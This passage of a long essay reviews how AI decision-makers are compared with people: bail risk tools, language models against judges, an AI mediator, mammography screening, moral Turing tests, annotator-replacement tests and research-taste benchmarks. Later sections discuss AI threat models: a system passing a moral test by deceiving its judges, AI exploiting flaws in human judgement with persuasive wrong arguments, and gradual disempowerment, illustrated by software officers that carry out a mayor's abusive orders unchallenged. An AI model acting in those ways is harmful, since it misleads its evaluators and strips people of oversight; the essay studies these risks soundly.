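For example, if a judge correctly releases 60 of 100 defendants when working alone and 62 of 100 with the scores, we can conclude that the scores prevented two unnecessary bail demands, even if we don't know which two.

The scores had some influence on the judge's decisions, as the table shows.

| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
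|---|---|---|
| Both favour release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge releases, tool recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge sets bail, tool recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favour bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation. But the judge's overall error rate, false positives and false negatives did not change significantly. The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the recommendation.

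The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so we can know its performance only within a range. The records show whether the person offended in the 195 cases where the unaided judge released somebody against the tool's recommendation, but not in the 89 cases where the judge set bail and the tool recommended release. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have demanded unnecessary bail much more often than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

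Whether the tool is worse overall depends on how one weighs the two errors. If a false negative costs 1 and a false positive costs *c*, the total cost is

false negatives + *c* × false positives.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool at values of *c* from 0.01 to 100. With any new crime as the outcome, the judge was clearly better when *c* was at least 1.78, and neither was clearly better below that. They write in their abstract that replacing the judge with an algorithm makes classification worse, which is a little stronger than this result. At equal weights, the tool's disadvantage was statistically clear for non-white arrestees but not for all arrestees together.

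The study contradicts the New York result less directly than it seems to. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges at the same jailing rate, so the model could do better only by choosing better whom to jail. The Dane County tool recommended bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. Some of its extra false positives therefore come from a lower threshold for recommending bail, which the county could change, and would occur even if the tool ranked defendants as well as the judge did.

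Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, now an old language model, the same facts as the tool and asked it to decide. Like the tool, it demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judge. The judge had the advantage of attending the hearing, and a newer model might do better. Testing one would not require another trial, because anyone can run it on the same 1,891 cases and calculate a range for it.

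They also looked for cases in which the judge should receive the scores. The best rule they found would provide the scores only for defendants with high scores and a warning of violence, and would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point. These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, so the final analysis could differ, but they fit the wider research on criminal risk assessment. Dyevre (2026) reviews that research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

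### Language models and cases that judges have decided

Most legal decisions have no later event to check them against. Researchers can still give a machine and human judges the same case and compare their answers, although a difference does not show who was right.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the earlier research. Sympathy influenced the judges, who paid less attention to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent just as strictly when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy and when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would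 rule.

Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the test case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger is hurt in a car accident after accepting a lift from a friend, and the court has to choose which state's law applies. Some versions supplied a rule and others a looser standard. A rule might require the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might call for the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute.

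GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. According to a passage from the paper quoted on Hacker News, judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5's perfect score is easier to interpret under the rule, because reasonable lawyers can disagree about how to apply a standard, and "correct" then means agreeing with the researchers' reading.

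A much larger comparison suggests that the strictness depends on the instructions. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions on short case descriptions from three language models, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict a judge's decision helped somewhat, but they were still far more rigid than people. It would be worrying if a value learner responded to instructions this way. If the parents said "save money", it might ignore everything else they care about, and if they said "make us happy", it might spend all their savings.

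The models also varied less than people in their answers. However, *Not ready for the bench* (2025), which tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language, found that changing the format of a question could produce wildly different conclusions. These findings are compatible, because a model can answer the same question consistently but change its answer when the question is reworded. The paper also found only a weak to moderate correlation between the models' answers and human judgements. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

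### Is strictness a virtue?

Even if a model were perfectly stable and followed the rules more closely than judges do, that alone would not show that it was a better judge. There are still good reasons to want strictness. People can plan around a rule if they know that courts will apply it. Sympathy also tends to favour defendants who resemble the judge or who can afford a lawyer to present them well. And when a judge departs from a statute, an unelected official is overriding an elected legislature. The choice-of-law experiment strengthens the case for strictness, because misreading the facts does not make a decision wiser.

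However, the people who write rules can't foresee every case. Suppose a court normally divides a couple's savings equally, but one parent gave up work for ten years to care for a disabled child. A judge who departs from the equal split may be doing what the people who wrote the rule would have wanted. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted for Posner and Saran and that they lightly edited, describes such departures as essential to judging. Posner and Saran also doubt that there are many cases where strict application of rules is all one wants.

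Posner's main argument is that law students decide as strictly as the models do, and few people would want students as judges. This is weak evidence that sympathy is part of a judge's skill, because experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or noticing that a witness is lying, but no better, or even worse, at ignoring a defendant's charm. Stronger evidence would show that the decisions sympathy influenced turned out better. A simulated appeal can't provide that, because its decisions have no consequences.

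The experiments measure how machines and judges differ, but which does better depends on the reader's standard. The models do better than judges on fidelity to rules and worse on agreement with experienced judges, though no machine could do better than a judge by the second standard.

### An AI mediator

Another option is to let the people affected do the scoring. Google DeepMind researchers did this with a language model system called the "Habermas Machine". Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a political or social issue. The system drafted a statement that all of them might endorse, the members criticised it, and the system revised it.

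*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) compared an AI's statements with those of human mediators. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

The human mediators were a fairly weak comparator because they were ordinary participants given the job, not professional mediators. Measuring approval also favoured the machine. The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reproduces a summary in which the researchers say they designed the system to maximise group approval ratings. A system trained this way should score well on approval, but it could do so either by finding real common ground or by wording a disagreement so smoothly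 that nobody notices it.

It is also unclear whether less division is an improvement. A mediator that moved participants with settled views closer together may have changed their minds without good reason. But if their views were still forming, helping them form a shared one may be what mediation is for, and approval ratings are the same in both cases.

Later work contains more argument than evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that, despite much speculation and many demonstrations, few researchers have tested how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the results are statistically sound, but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. A useful next test would pair the system with professional mediators and ask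 participants months later whether they still endorsed the statement.

### A trial with an agreed outcome and a fixed margin

The MASAI breast-screening trial shows how much easier a comparison becomes when everybody agrees on the outcome. It compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading, which was also an institution's normal practice. In the AI group, AI sorted the scans so that one radiologist read some and two read the rest, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group.

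The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those that doctors diagnose between scheduled screenings. This rate is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because a programme can raise that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. Doctors treat the tumours they find, so nobody learns what would have happened without treatment, which is a form of the selective labels problem. A woman with a clear scan is not treated, so if she has a dangerous tumour, it usually becomes apparent later.

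The investigators set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, according to the trial's abstract, which the Institut national du cancer reproduces. To meet it, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it had to stay below 1.2. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

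The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, which gives a ratio of 0.88. Because these counts are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed, but it would have failed on the same data if the margin had been 15%. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The choice of 20% is a value judgement. At a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, it allows about one more per 2,800 women in return for benefits such as less work for radiologists. People may think that too generous, but they can see what the investigators accepted, and the investigators could not change it after seeing the results.

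The bail study had no such commitment. If Dane County had announced beforehand that an unnecessary bail demand counts twice as much as a new crime, the judge would have won, while equal weights would have produced no overall verdict. A county could commit to weights before the next study, but it would probably have to settle a political argument about them first.

### After the first decision

If we follow Demsetz and compare real arrangements, we should compare a learner with the whole court system, including the ways it corrects itself. But the legal studies above all score single decisions.

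Appeals can reverse the result of such a comparison. Suppose judges decide 12 of 100 cases wrongly and appeal courts correct 5 of them, leaving 7 errors. A learner decides only 9 wrongly, but nobody can appeal, so all 9 errors remain. The learner therefore does better than the judges alone but worse than the judges and appeal courts together.

One could allow appeals against the learner's decisions, but an appeal court usually examines the reasons for a decision, and Posner doubts that the reasons a language model gives are what produced its answer. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects that even a correct prediction of a good judge's decision would lack the reasons that a judgment needs, because it would come from correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection is much weaker if a human appeal judge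 hears the case afresh. Posner also acknowledges that human judges' published reasons often differ from their actual ones, so a fair comparison can't assume that the court's explanations are sincere.

Legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, is harder to include. Posner says of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The bail trial excludes this concern by design. Its calculations require that defendants behave the same way whether or not the judge saw the scores, so the researchers assume that defendants don't know whether the judge saw them. The estimate for the algorithm deciding alone similarly assumes that people would behave the same if a machine had made the decision. But a defendant who thinks a machine has no right to decide might be less likely to return to court, which would make the machine's real results worse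 than the estimate.

*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the general assumption behind such comparisons that a system that reproduces a judge's decisions and justifications can replace the judge without significantly changing the legal system. A more cautious approach would use models only for particular steps. The paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) proposes a way to identify where in a court's work models can be used without violating due process, the right to fair legal procedure.

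Courts also change over the years, partly because judges disagree. When two courts read a statute differently, lawyers can see how each reading works in practice, and a higher court can choose between them. A study of individual decisions counts this disagreement as inconsistency, and a single model that decided every case would remove most of it.

Replacing judges with a single model would also remove the evidence needed to check the model. Kleinberg and colleagues could test a stricter policy only because a lenient judge had released people whom other judges would have jailed. If one model made every bail decision, nobody would release the people it jailed, so the records would not show which detentions were unnecessary. A court that adopted such a model would have to keep some judges deciding independently, or release some defendants at random, to find out whether the model still did better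 than the judges it replaced.

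## Can people's judgements show whether a learner decides as well as a person?

Researchers who compared bail decisions could count missed court dates, but many of the decisions a value learner would make have no outcome to measure. If parents skip a summer holiday to pay for a grandmother's hearing aids, no later event shows whether they were right, and the only evidence is what people think of the decision. People then supply both the decisions the learner has to match and the judgements used to score it.

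### Which of the two is less moral?

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered how to tell whether a machine behaves morally. They started from Alan Turing's imitation test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. In a moral version, judges would try to tell a machine's conduct from a human's, but a machine could fail by behaving noticeably better than people do. The philosophers therefore suggested a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges read pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and say which is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't pick its conduct as less moral significantly more often than the human's.

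The word "significantly" makes a small test easy to pass. With 100 pairs, a machine fails at the usual 5% level if judges call it the less moral one at least 59 times. With 10 pairs, it still passes if they call it less moral 8 times, because chance alone gives a result at least that bad slightly more than 5% of the time. A non-inferiority trial like MASAI puts the burden of proof on the new method, so a trial that is too small will usually fail.

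Allen and colleagues also worried that a machine could pass on its overall record while doing some things that judges consider clearly wrong, and worse than what the human did. One could require the machine to be judged at least as good as the human in every comparison, but people might still expect more of machines than of one another.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the whole approach because a system can pass by deceiving its judges or by giving acceptable answers for bad reasons. They would rather have engineers build systems that explicitly represent the norms behind their decisions, so that other people can inspect those norms. This would work well for a rule such as never spending the rent money. It is much harder with a language model, because nobody wrote its norms down, or with a family that hasn't agreed on its norms.

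### Ratings of moral advice

The first systematic test with a language model came more than twenty years after the proposal. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. One passage in each pair was the first answer OpenAI's GPT-4 gave, and the other was the best answer the researchers had collected from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed.

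Participants compared the passages on ten qualities and could choose neither. On average, GPT-4 led by 3.0 pairs out of ten on intelligence, 2.1 on how much participants agreed with it and 1.2 on virtue. Neither side led on compassion. A participant who chose GPT-4 six times and the student four times would give GPT-4 a lead of about 2.1. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect because most participants favoured GPT-4, though each did so only mildly.

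GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Once participants knew that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified it correctly more than half the time. When asked how the passages differed, about 70% of participants selected word choice and about 70% selected length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324.

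Undergraduates are a fairly weak standard of comparison for moral advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues used a stronger one in their 2025 paper, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher. A columnist has to entertain readers as well as advise them, but the result is still impressive for a model that is now old.

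### Sounding better and deciding better

In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both said that the act was wrong, so participants were comparing two explanations of the same verdict. A system can explain verdicts well without reaching better ones. Its manner may also affect how people see it. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how displays of confidence and personal-sounding opinions lead people to see a system as more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice.

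An evaluator can separate judges' ratings of the decision from their ratings of the writing by having each side also explain the other's decision. Suppose the parents want to keep the violin lessons and the assistant wants to put the money into the pension instead. Judges rate each combination of decision and writer out of 10, with these invented results.

| Decision | Explained by the parents | Explained by the assistant |
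|---|---|---|
| The parents' | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| The assistant's | 4.5 | 6.0 |

If each side explains only its own decision, as in the experiments above, the assistant wins 6.0 to 5.0. But when the same side explains both decisions, the parents' decision scores half a point higher. The assistant wins only because its writing adds 1.5 points to either decision.

Nobody seems to have run this test on moral advice. Aharoni and colleagues suggest matching the passages more closely in length, or asking both sides for illustrations instead of text. Either would help, but the judges would still be strangers who aren't affected by the decisions they rate.

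### Matching people as well as they match themselves

One can avoid the problem of style by checking only whether the learner gives the same answer as the person. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so a perfect match is too much to expect. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) therefore measured a model against how consistently people repeated their own answers.

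An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The main measure was

normalised accuracy = model's match with the person ÷ person's match with their own earlier answers.

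The model matched people's answers 68.85% of the time, and people matched their own answers 81.25% of the time, so the normalised accuracy is about 0.85 (68.85 ÷ 81.25).

This score overstates how well the model does, because random guessing would be right 27.03% of the time and so would score 0.33. Subtracting the guessing rate from both figures gives 41.82 ÷ 54.22, so the model covers about 77% of the distance between guessing and a person's own consistency.

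A later version of the paper used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it people's answers to other survey questions as well as the interviews. In a sample of 200 participants, the model matched people's answers 73% of the time, while people matched their own answers 80% of the time, a ratio of 0.91. It did much worse at predicting choices in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompt-based simulations predicted individual choices better than the sample's average choice did. The simulated players were too inclined to maximise their earnings, which would be a worrying fault in a system that managed a family's money.

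A more basic limitation is that normalised accuracy can't show whether a learner improves on the person. Suppose the mother makes 100 yes-or-no spending choices and, after thinking them over, would endorse 80 of them. An assistant makes all 100 as she would endorse them, so it matches her actual choices 80% of the time. Its score depends on what kind of mistakes she makes:

- If her 20 mistakes are habits, she repeats them two weeks later and matches herself 100% of the time. The assistant scores 0.80, and a copy that reproduced every mistake would score 1.
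- If they are random slips, she matches herself only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The assistant then scores 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18.

The assistant's decisions are equally good in both cases. Its score depends on how well it predicts what she usually does, which isn't always what she would endorse.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If the mother had never thought about how much the violin mattered until she took the survey, her second answer may be more considered than her first. The calculation still counts the first as correct and the change as inconsistency.

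### When may a model replace one of several people?

Using several people as the standard makes the result depend less on one person's habits, but they may disagree. MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts, needed a definite answer for every training case. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out, this meant it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could only approximate the one who trained it.

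Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that allows for disagreement. It is for researchers who want a language model to take over work such as rating summaries or labelling images, and it has five steps:

1. At least three people label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks whether the model or that person agrees more with everyone else.
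3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts.
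5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The model may replace a human if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three friends of the family label 100 purchases as sensible or wasteful, and the model is compared with one of them, Ruth, on how well each agrees with the other two. The model agrees more on 15 purchases, Ruth agrees more on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 80% and Ruth's is 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 65%. It does so by a statistically significant margin, so it counts as beating Ruth even though she agreed with the others more often. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 75%, and 100 purchases are too few to show that it does.

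The allowance often decides the outcome. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets. Above 0.3 the models passed almost everywhere, and below 0.05 they failed almost everywhere. The suggested values also let a model fall further behind experts than behind crowd workers, because experts cost more. That is reasonable when the aim is to save money on research, but not when a decision could hurt somebody. Calderon and colleagues do advise researchers to consider the consequences of mistakes when they choose the allowance.

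They also warn that a model can pass if it is compared with careless people, so researchers should always report how well the human raters agreed. They prove that a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's label or, for numerical ratings, the average. If two of the three friends wrongly think violin lessons are a waste, a model scores higher by agreeing with them.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and measures how much the panel's agreement falls. Agreement of 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. One of the paper's datasets, Scruples, contains people's moral verdicts on real-life anecdotes. Human agreement there was 0.38, which leaves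 0.62 of disagreement, so agreement could fall by 0.062, to about 0.32. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the panel, agreement rose to 0.45.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 95 of 201 pairings when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task. With the standard prompt, every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews and none passed on one about persuasion.

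Higher agreement isn't always an improvement, because a model that gives the majority's answer makes a divided panel look as if it agreed. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but three of them failed when tested against Latinx raters alone. Omar and colleagues recommend testing each group separately if the aim is to represent different points of view. They also offer a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much.

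Omar and colleagues could check the test on one set of images because the correct labels were known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right, as they were on about 94% of these images. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters.

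### Choosing between research proposals

Some judgements require expertise and still can't be checked quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairwise comparisons to test whether language models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

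With 92 pairs, the margin of error around 60% is about 10 points either way. The model clearly did worse than people and was barely distinguishable from guessing.

Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that human judgement has to serve as the truth for tasks this hard to verify. People often disagree about proposals, so the researchers looked for pairs on which people agree. This makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out proposals that divide experts, which may include some of the most original. A model better than the researchers at spotting good ideas would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

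Another benchmark, *TastyBench*, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. Citation speed is a recorded outcome that doesn't require experts to judge, but papers also gather citations for being fashionable. The most convincing test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair, which would take far more time and money.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model they had noticed wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. If so, the comparison is between people and a model that both worked quickly, and either might do better with more time.

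In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues published recommendations for human baselines, the human scores that evaluators compare models with. They say evaluators should report who took part, how they were recruited, and what time, tools and pay they had. Evaluators should also keep conditions for people and models as similar as the purpose allows, which requires judgement. For example, parents could make a plan at nine in the evening with a child still awake, or they could have a free afternoon, a spreadsheet and $100 if they still like the plan in a year. Comparing an assistant with the tired parents shows whether it would help in practice, while comparing it with the rested parents shows how much of its advantage comes from having more time.

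### People as both comparator and yardstick

If we score a learner by its agreement with a group of people, as in the *Judge AI* experiment, a learner that disagrees with them can't score better than they do, however good its reasons are.

It helps to have one panel make the decisions and a second panel compare them with the learner's. The first panel then no longer wins automatically, because the second may prefer what the learner did. But the two panels can still share mistakes. Suppose the learner makes the better decision in 58 of 100 cases, but in 10 of those both panels make the same mistake, such as caring too little about pensions. If the second panel judges the other 90 cases correctly, it prefers the learner in 48 and the first panel in 42. It also prefers the first panel in the 10 cases where they share a mistake, so the first panel wins by 52 to 48. Judges from another generation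 might not share that mistake, though they would probably make others.

Blinding the judges stops them from favouring or penalising a decision because a machine made it. It worked for Aharoni and colleagues because hardly any of their participants suspected a machine, but most could recognise GPT-4's passages once they tried. Judges are more likely to look for a machine now that so many people use language models. Having one writer rewrite both sides' explanations in the same style would help hide which side wrote them, and would also reduce the advantage of sounding better.

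An evaluator can also break a judgement into smaller questions, some of which can be checked. If a family's spending plan includes violin lessons for the eldest child, the evaluator can calculate whether the plan leaves enough for the rent and observe whether the child practises. Judges can then concentrate on whether the lessons are worth the money, which can't be checked in the same way.

Finally, judges can have more time. They could give a verdict, hear the best case against it and decide again a month later. A verdict they still hold then is better evidence than a first reaction. But if the judges had no settled view to begin with, they may form one during the month, and whoever writes the arguments will influence it. The learner shouldn't write them, for the same reason that it shouldn't influence the people whose values determine its score. As a precaution, two groups of judges could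 reflect separately, with arguments prepared by different people. If both groups reach the same verdict, it probably doesn't depend on who wrote the arguments. If the verdicts differ, the evaluator should record the question as unsettled and give the point to neither side.

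## Is doing no worse than people too low a bar?

A learner can pass a fair comparison with people and still disappoint. If two parents regret 12 of every 100 purchases they make, an assistant whose choices they regret equally often has done no worse than people, but few families would pay for it. The objection that this bar is too low has several versions, which call for different fixes.

### When almost anything beats the alternative

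Armstrong, who hopes that all the reasonable ways of combining a person's preferences lead to adequate outcomes, has explained what "adequate" means with a simple case, in which an AI maximises

*U* = *q* × *P* + (1 − *q*) × *H*.

Here *P* measures how far people get what they prefer, *H* measures how much pleasure they feel, and *q* is the weight on preferences. At *q* = 5%, people are generally content, and the AI follows their preferences when this doesn't make them unhappy. At 95%, they get anything they want unless it would cause huge misery. These settings would produce very different worlds over the whole future, but Armstrong counts everything between them as adequate because none of it resembles the disaster that a randomly chosen goal would bring. The danger is at the ends of the scale. At 0% people would be happy but the AI would ignore their wishes, and at 100% they might get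 everything they asked for and be miserable.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, asked why 5% should be safe if values close to 0% are a disaster. Dai also pointed out that if moving from 100% to 5% halves *P*, and *P* turns out to be the correct measure of value, the move is as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything.

Armstrong answered that no value of *q* is the true one, because people's preferences aren't definite enough to fix it. People care about both things, and they mind losing something they value more than they enjoy gaining it. Maximising one value also tends to push the others to extremes, so a mixture describes people better than either value alone. A formal theory in which an extreme *q* was correct would contradict what people today prefer, and Armstrong sees no reason to follow such a theory. He admitted he couldn't say exactly how close to an extreme is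 too close, and suggested that an AI might do better to maximise something like the smaller of the two scores.

That suggestion is important because giving preferences a weight of 5% doesn't guarantee them a 5% share. For example, an AI might divide $1,000 between satisfying preferences and providing pleasure. The table shows *P* as a percentage of its maximum.

| Rule | Every dollar adds one point | Score is the square root of the dollars spent |
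|---|---|---|
| 5% weight on preferences | 0% | 5% |
| 40% weight on preferences | 0% | 55% |
| Maximise the smaller score | 50% | 71% |

If every dollar adds one point, the AI spends everything on pleasure at any weight below 50%. Armstrong's range then includes the outcome it was meant to exclude. Weights protect both values only if spending on each brings diminishing returns.

Dai's objection is somewhat weaker when values are constructed, since "half the value" assumes that *P* is correct. But the objection can hold even if there is no correct answer beforehand. If the parents would firmly settle on 90% after thinking it over, an assistant that ran the house at 5% would fail them by their own standards. Armstrong's answer applies only to the part of the range that they would leave open.

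A random goal is also much easier to beat than a person. Few families would run their lives at 5%, so an assistant that did would probably do worse than the parents, which makes "no worse than people" already a stricter test than Armstrong's. If the parents are easy to beat too, we can also compare learners with one another. An assistant with 10 regrets per 100 does better than the parents, who have 12, but worse than a rival with 4.

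### Harmless because weak

Some people are safe to live with mainly because they can't do much. Dai developed this idea in two posts from December 2018, which LessWrong lists under *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be immune to these failures. People formed their moral judgements in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range those judgements might be close to random.

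A well-meaning AI could take people out of that range. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking can develop, invent pleasures they can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are persuasive and wrong. Even an honest attempt to find out what people most want could turn into a search for the cases where their judgement fails. In one of Dai's examples, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious, and the player must decide whether shutting the game down is acceptable. It is unclear whether saving the game first would help if the player never means to resume it. Leaving it running isn't automatically the safe choice either, because using the computer for something else might do more good.

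Other researchers were less pessimistic. One argued that people can reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange, and that such reasoning has already worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Another trusted instinct more, since a grand theory may lead people to endorse killing a whole class of people even though it feels wrong. Dai thought that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want.

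In a similar discussion, two people considered what would happen if a friend suddenly became ten times as intelligent. One expected this to make the world worse, because most people's mistakes stay small and cancel out, whereas dictators have the power to carry theirs out. The other asked whether it would then be better to make the friend ten times less intelligent, which is the reversal test again. The first accepted that humanity would probably be safer from itself if people were less clever.

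The point about power applies to ordinary households. Suppose the mother misjudges one investment in 50 and loses half of what she put in. She never moves more than $1,000 at a time, because the father would object, so her mistakes cost up to $10 per decision on average. An assistant that had the same judgement but controlled a $60,000 pension could lose an average of $600 per decision. To lose no more than she does, it would have to be wrong at most once in 3,000 decisions.

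The best reply to Dai is therefore that doing no worse than people is quite a high bar if the comparison is made properly. The value learner should be compared with the mother together with her spending limit, her husband and her bank, and the measure should be money lost instead of how often each side is right.

This doesn't help with the strange situations, because nobody has a record of how the family behaves with unlimited wealth or with conscious software in its care. The family might behave badly, in which case a learner could match it and still be dreadful. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner considers a similar case, an AI that imitates human patterns of thought but thinks faster and for longer. He expects it to avoid most obviously bad things better than people do, which is "not a ringing endorsement, but it's a start." He also worries that if designers increase its speed and power too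 far, its behaviour may stop reflecting the values of the human-like reasoning inside it.

### When every replacement passes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't run without them. Voters and consumers steer institutions deliberately, but this dependence has an effect even when nobody intends it. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can use their discretion when a rule would be cruel. A state that lives on oil revenue instead has less reason to attend to its citizens' needs.

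If machines replace people throughout these institutions, the institutions stop depending on people, even if every machine does its job. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system pursues its goals as specified.

Suppose a city housing office has 100 officers who handle evictions. The mayor orders them to evict tenants who supported the opposition, and each officer independently has a 2% chance of refusing and telling a newspaper. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The city then replaces the officers one by one with software that decides ordinary cases exactly as well but carries out whatever the mayor orders.

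| Human officers left | Chance that somebody exposes the order |
|---|---|
| 100 | 86.7% |
| 99 | 86.5% |
| 50 | 63.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first replacement lowers the chance by about 0.3 percentage points, and no single replacement lowers it by more than 2. A sensible margin would probably allow each replacement. An evaluator who scored only ordinary cases would see no loss, even after every officer had been replaced.

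Kulveit and colleagues add that repairing one institution can weaken another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits to support people who lose their jobs, those people still have an income, but they now depend for it on a state that no longer needs their work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out people's ability to fight back. The account describes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance, political conflict and changes of opinion. People also respond to what they think is coming. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their influence might revolt while they still have it.

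This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. It offers less support for the comparative standard, because resistance depends on people noticing a loss, and a long series of successful comparisons would suggest there was none. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace people who resist, and they think AI in the police and the army could make protest much less effective.

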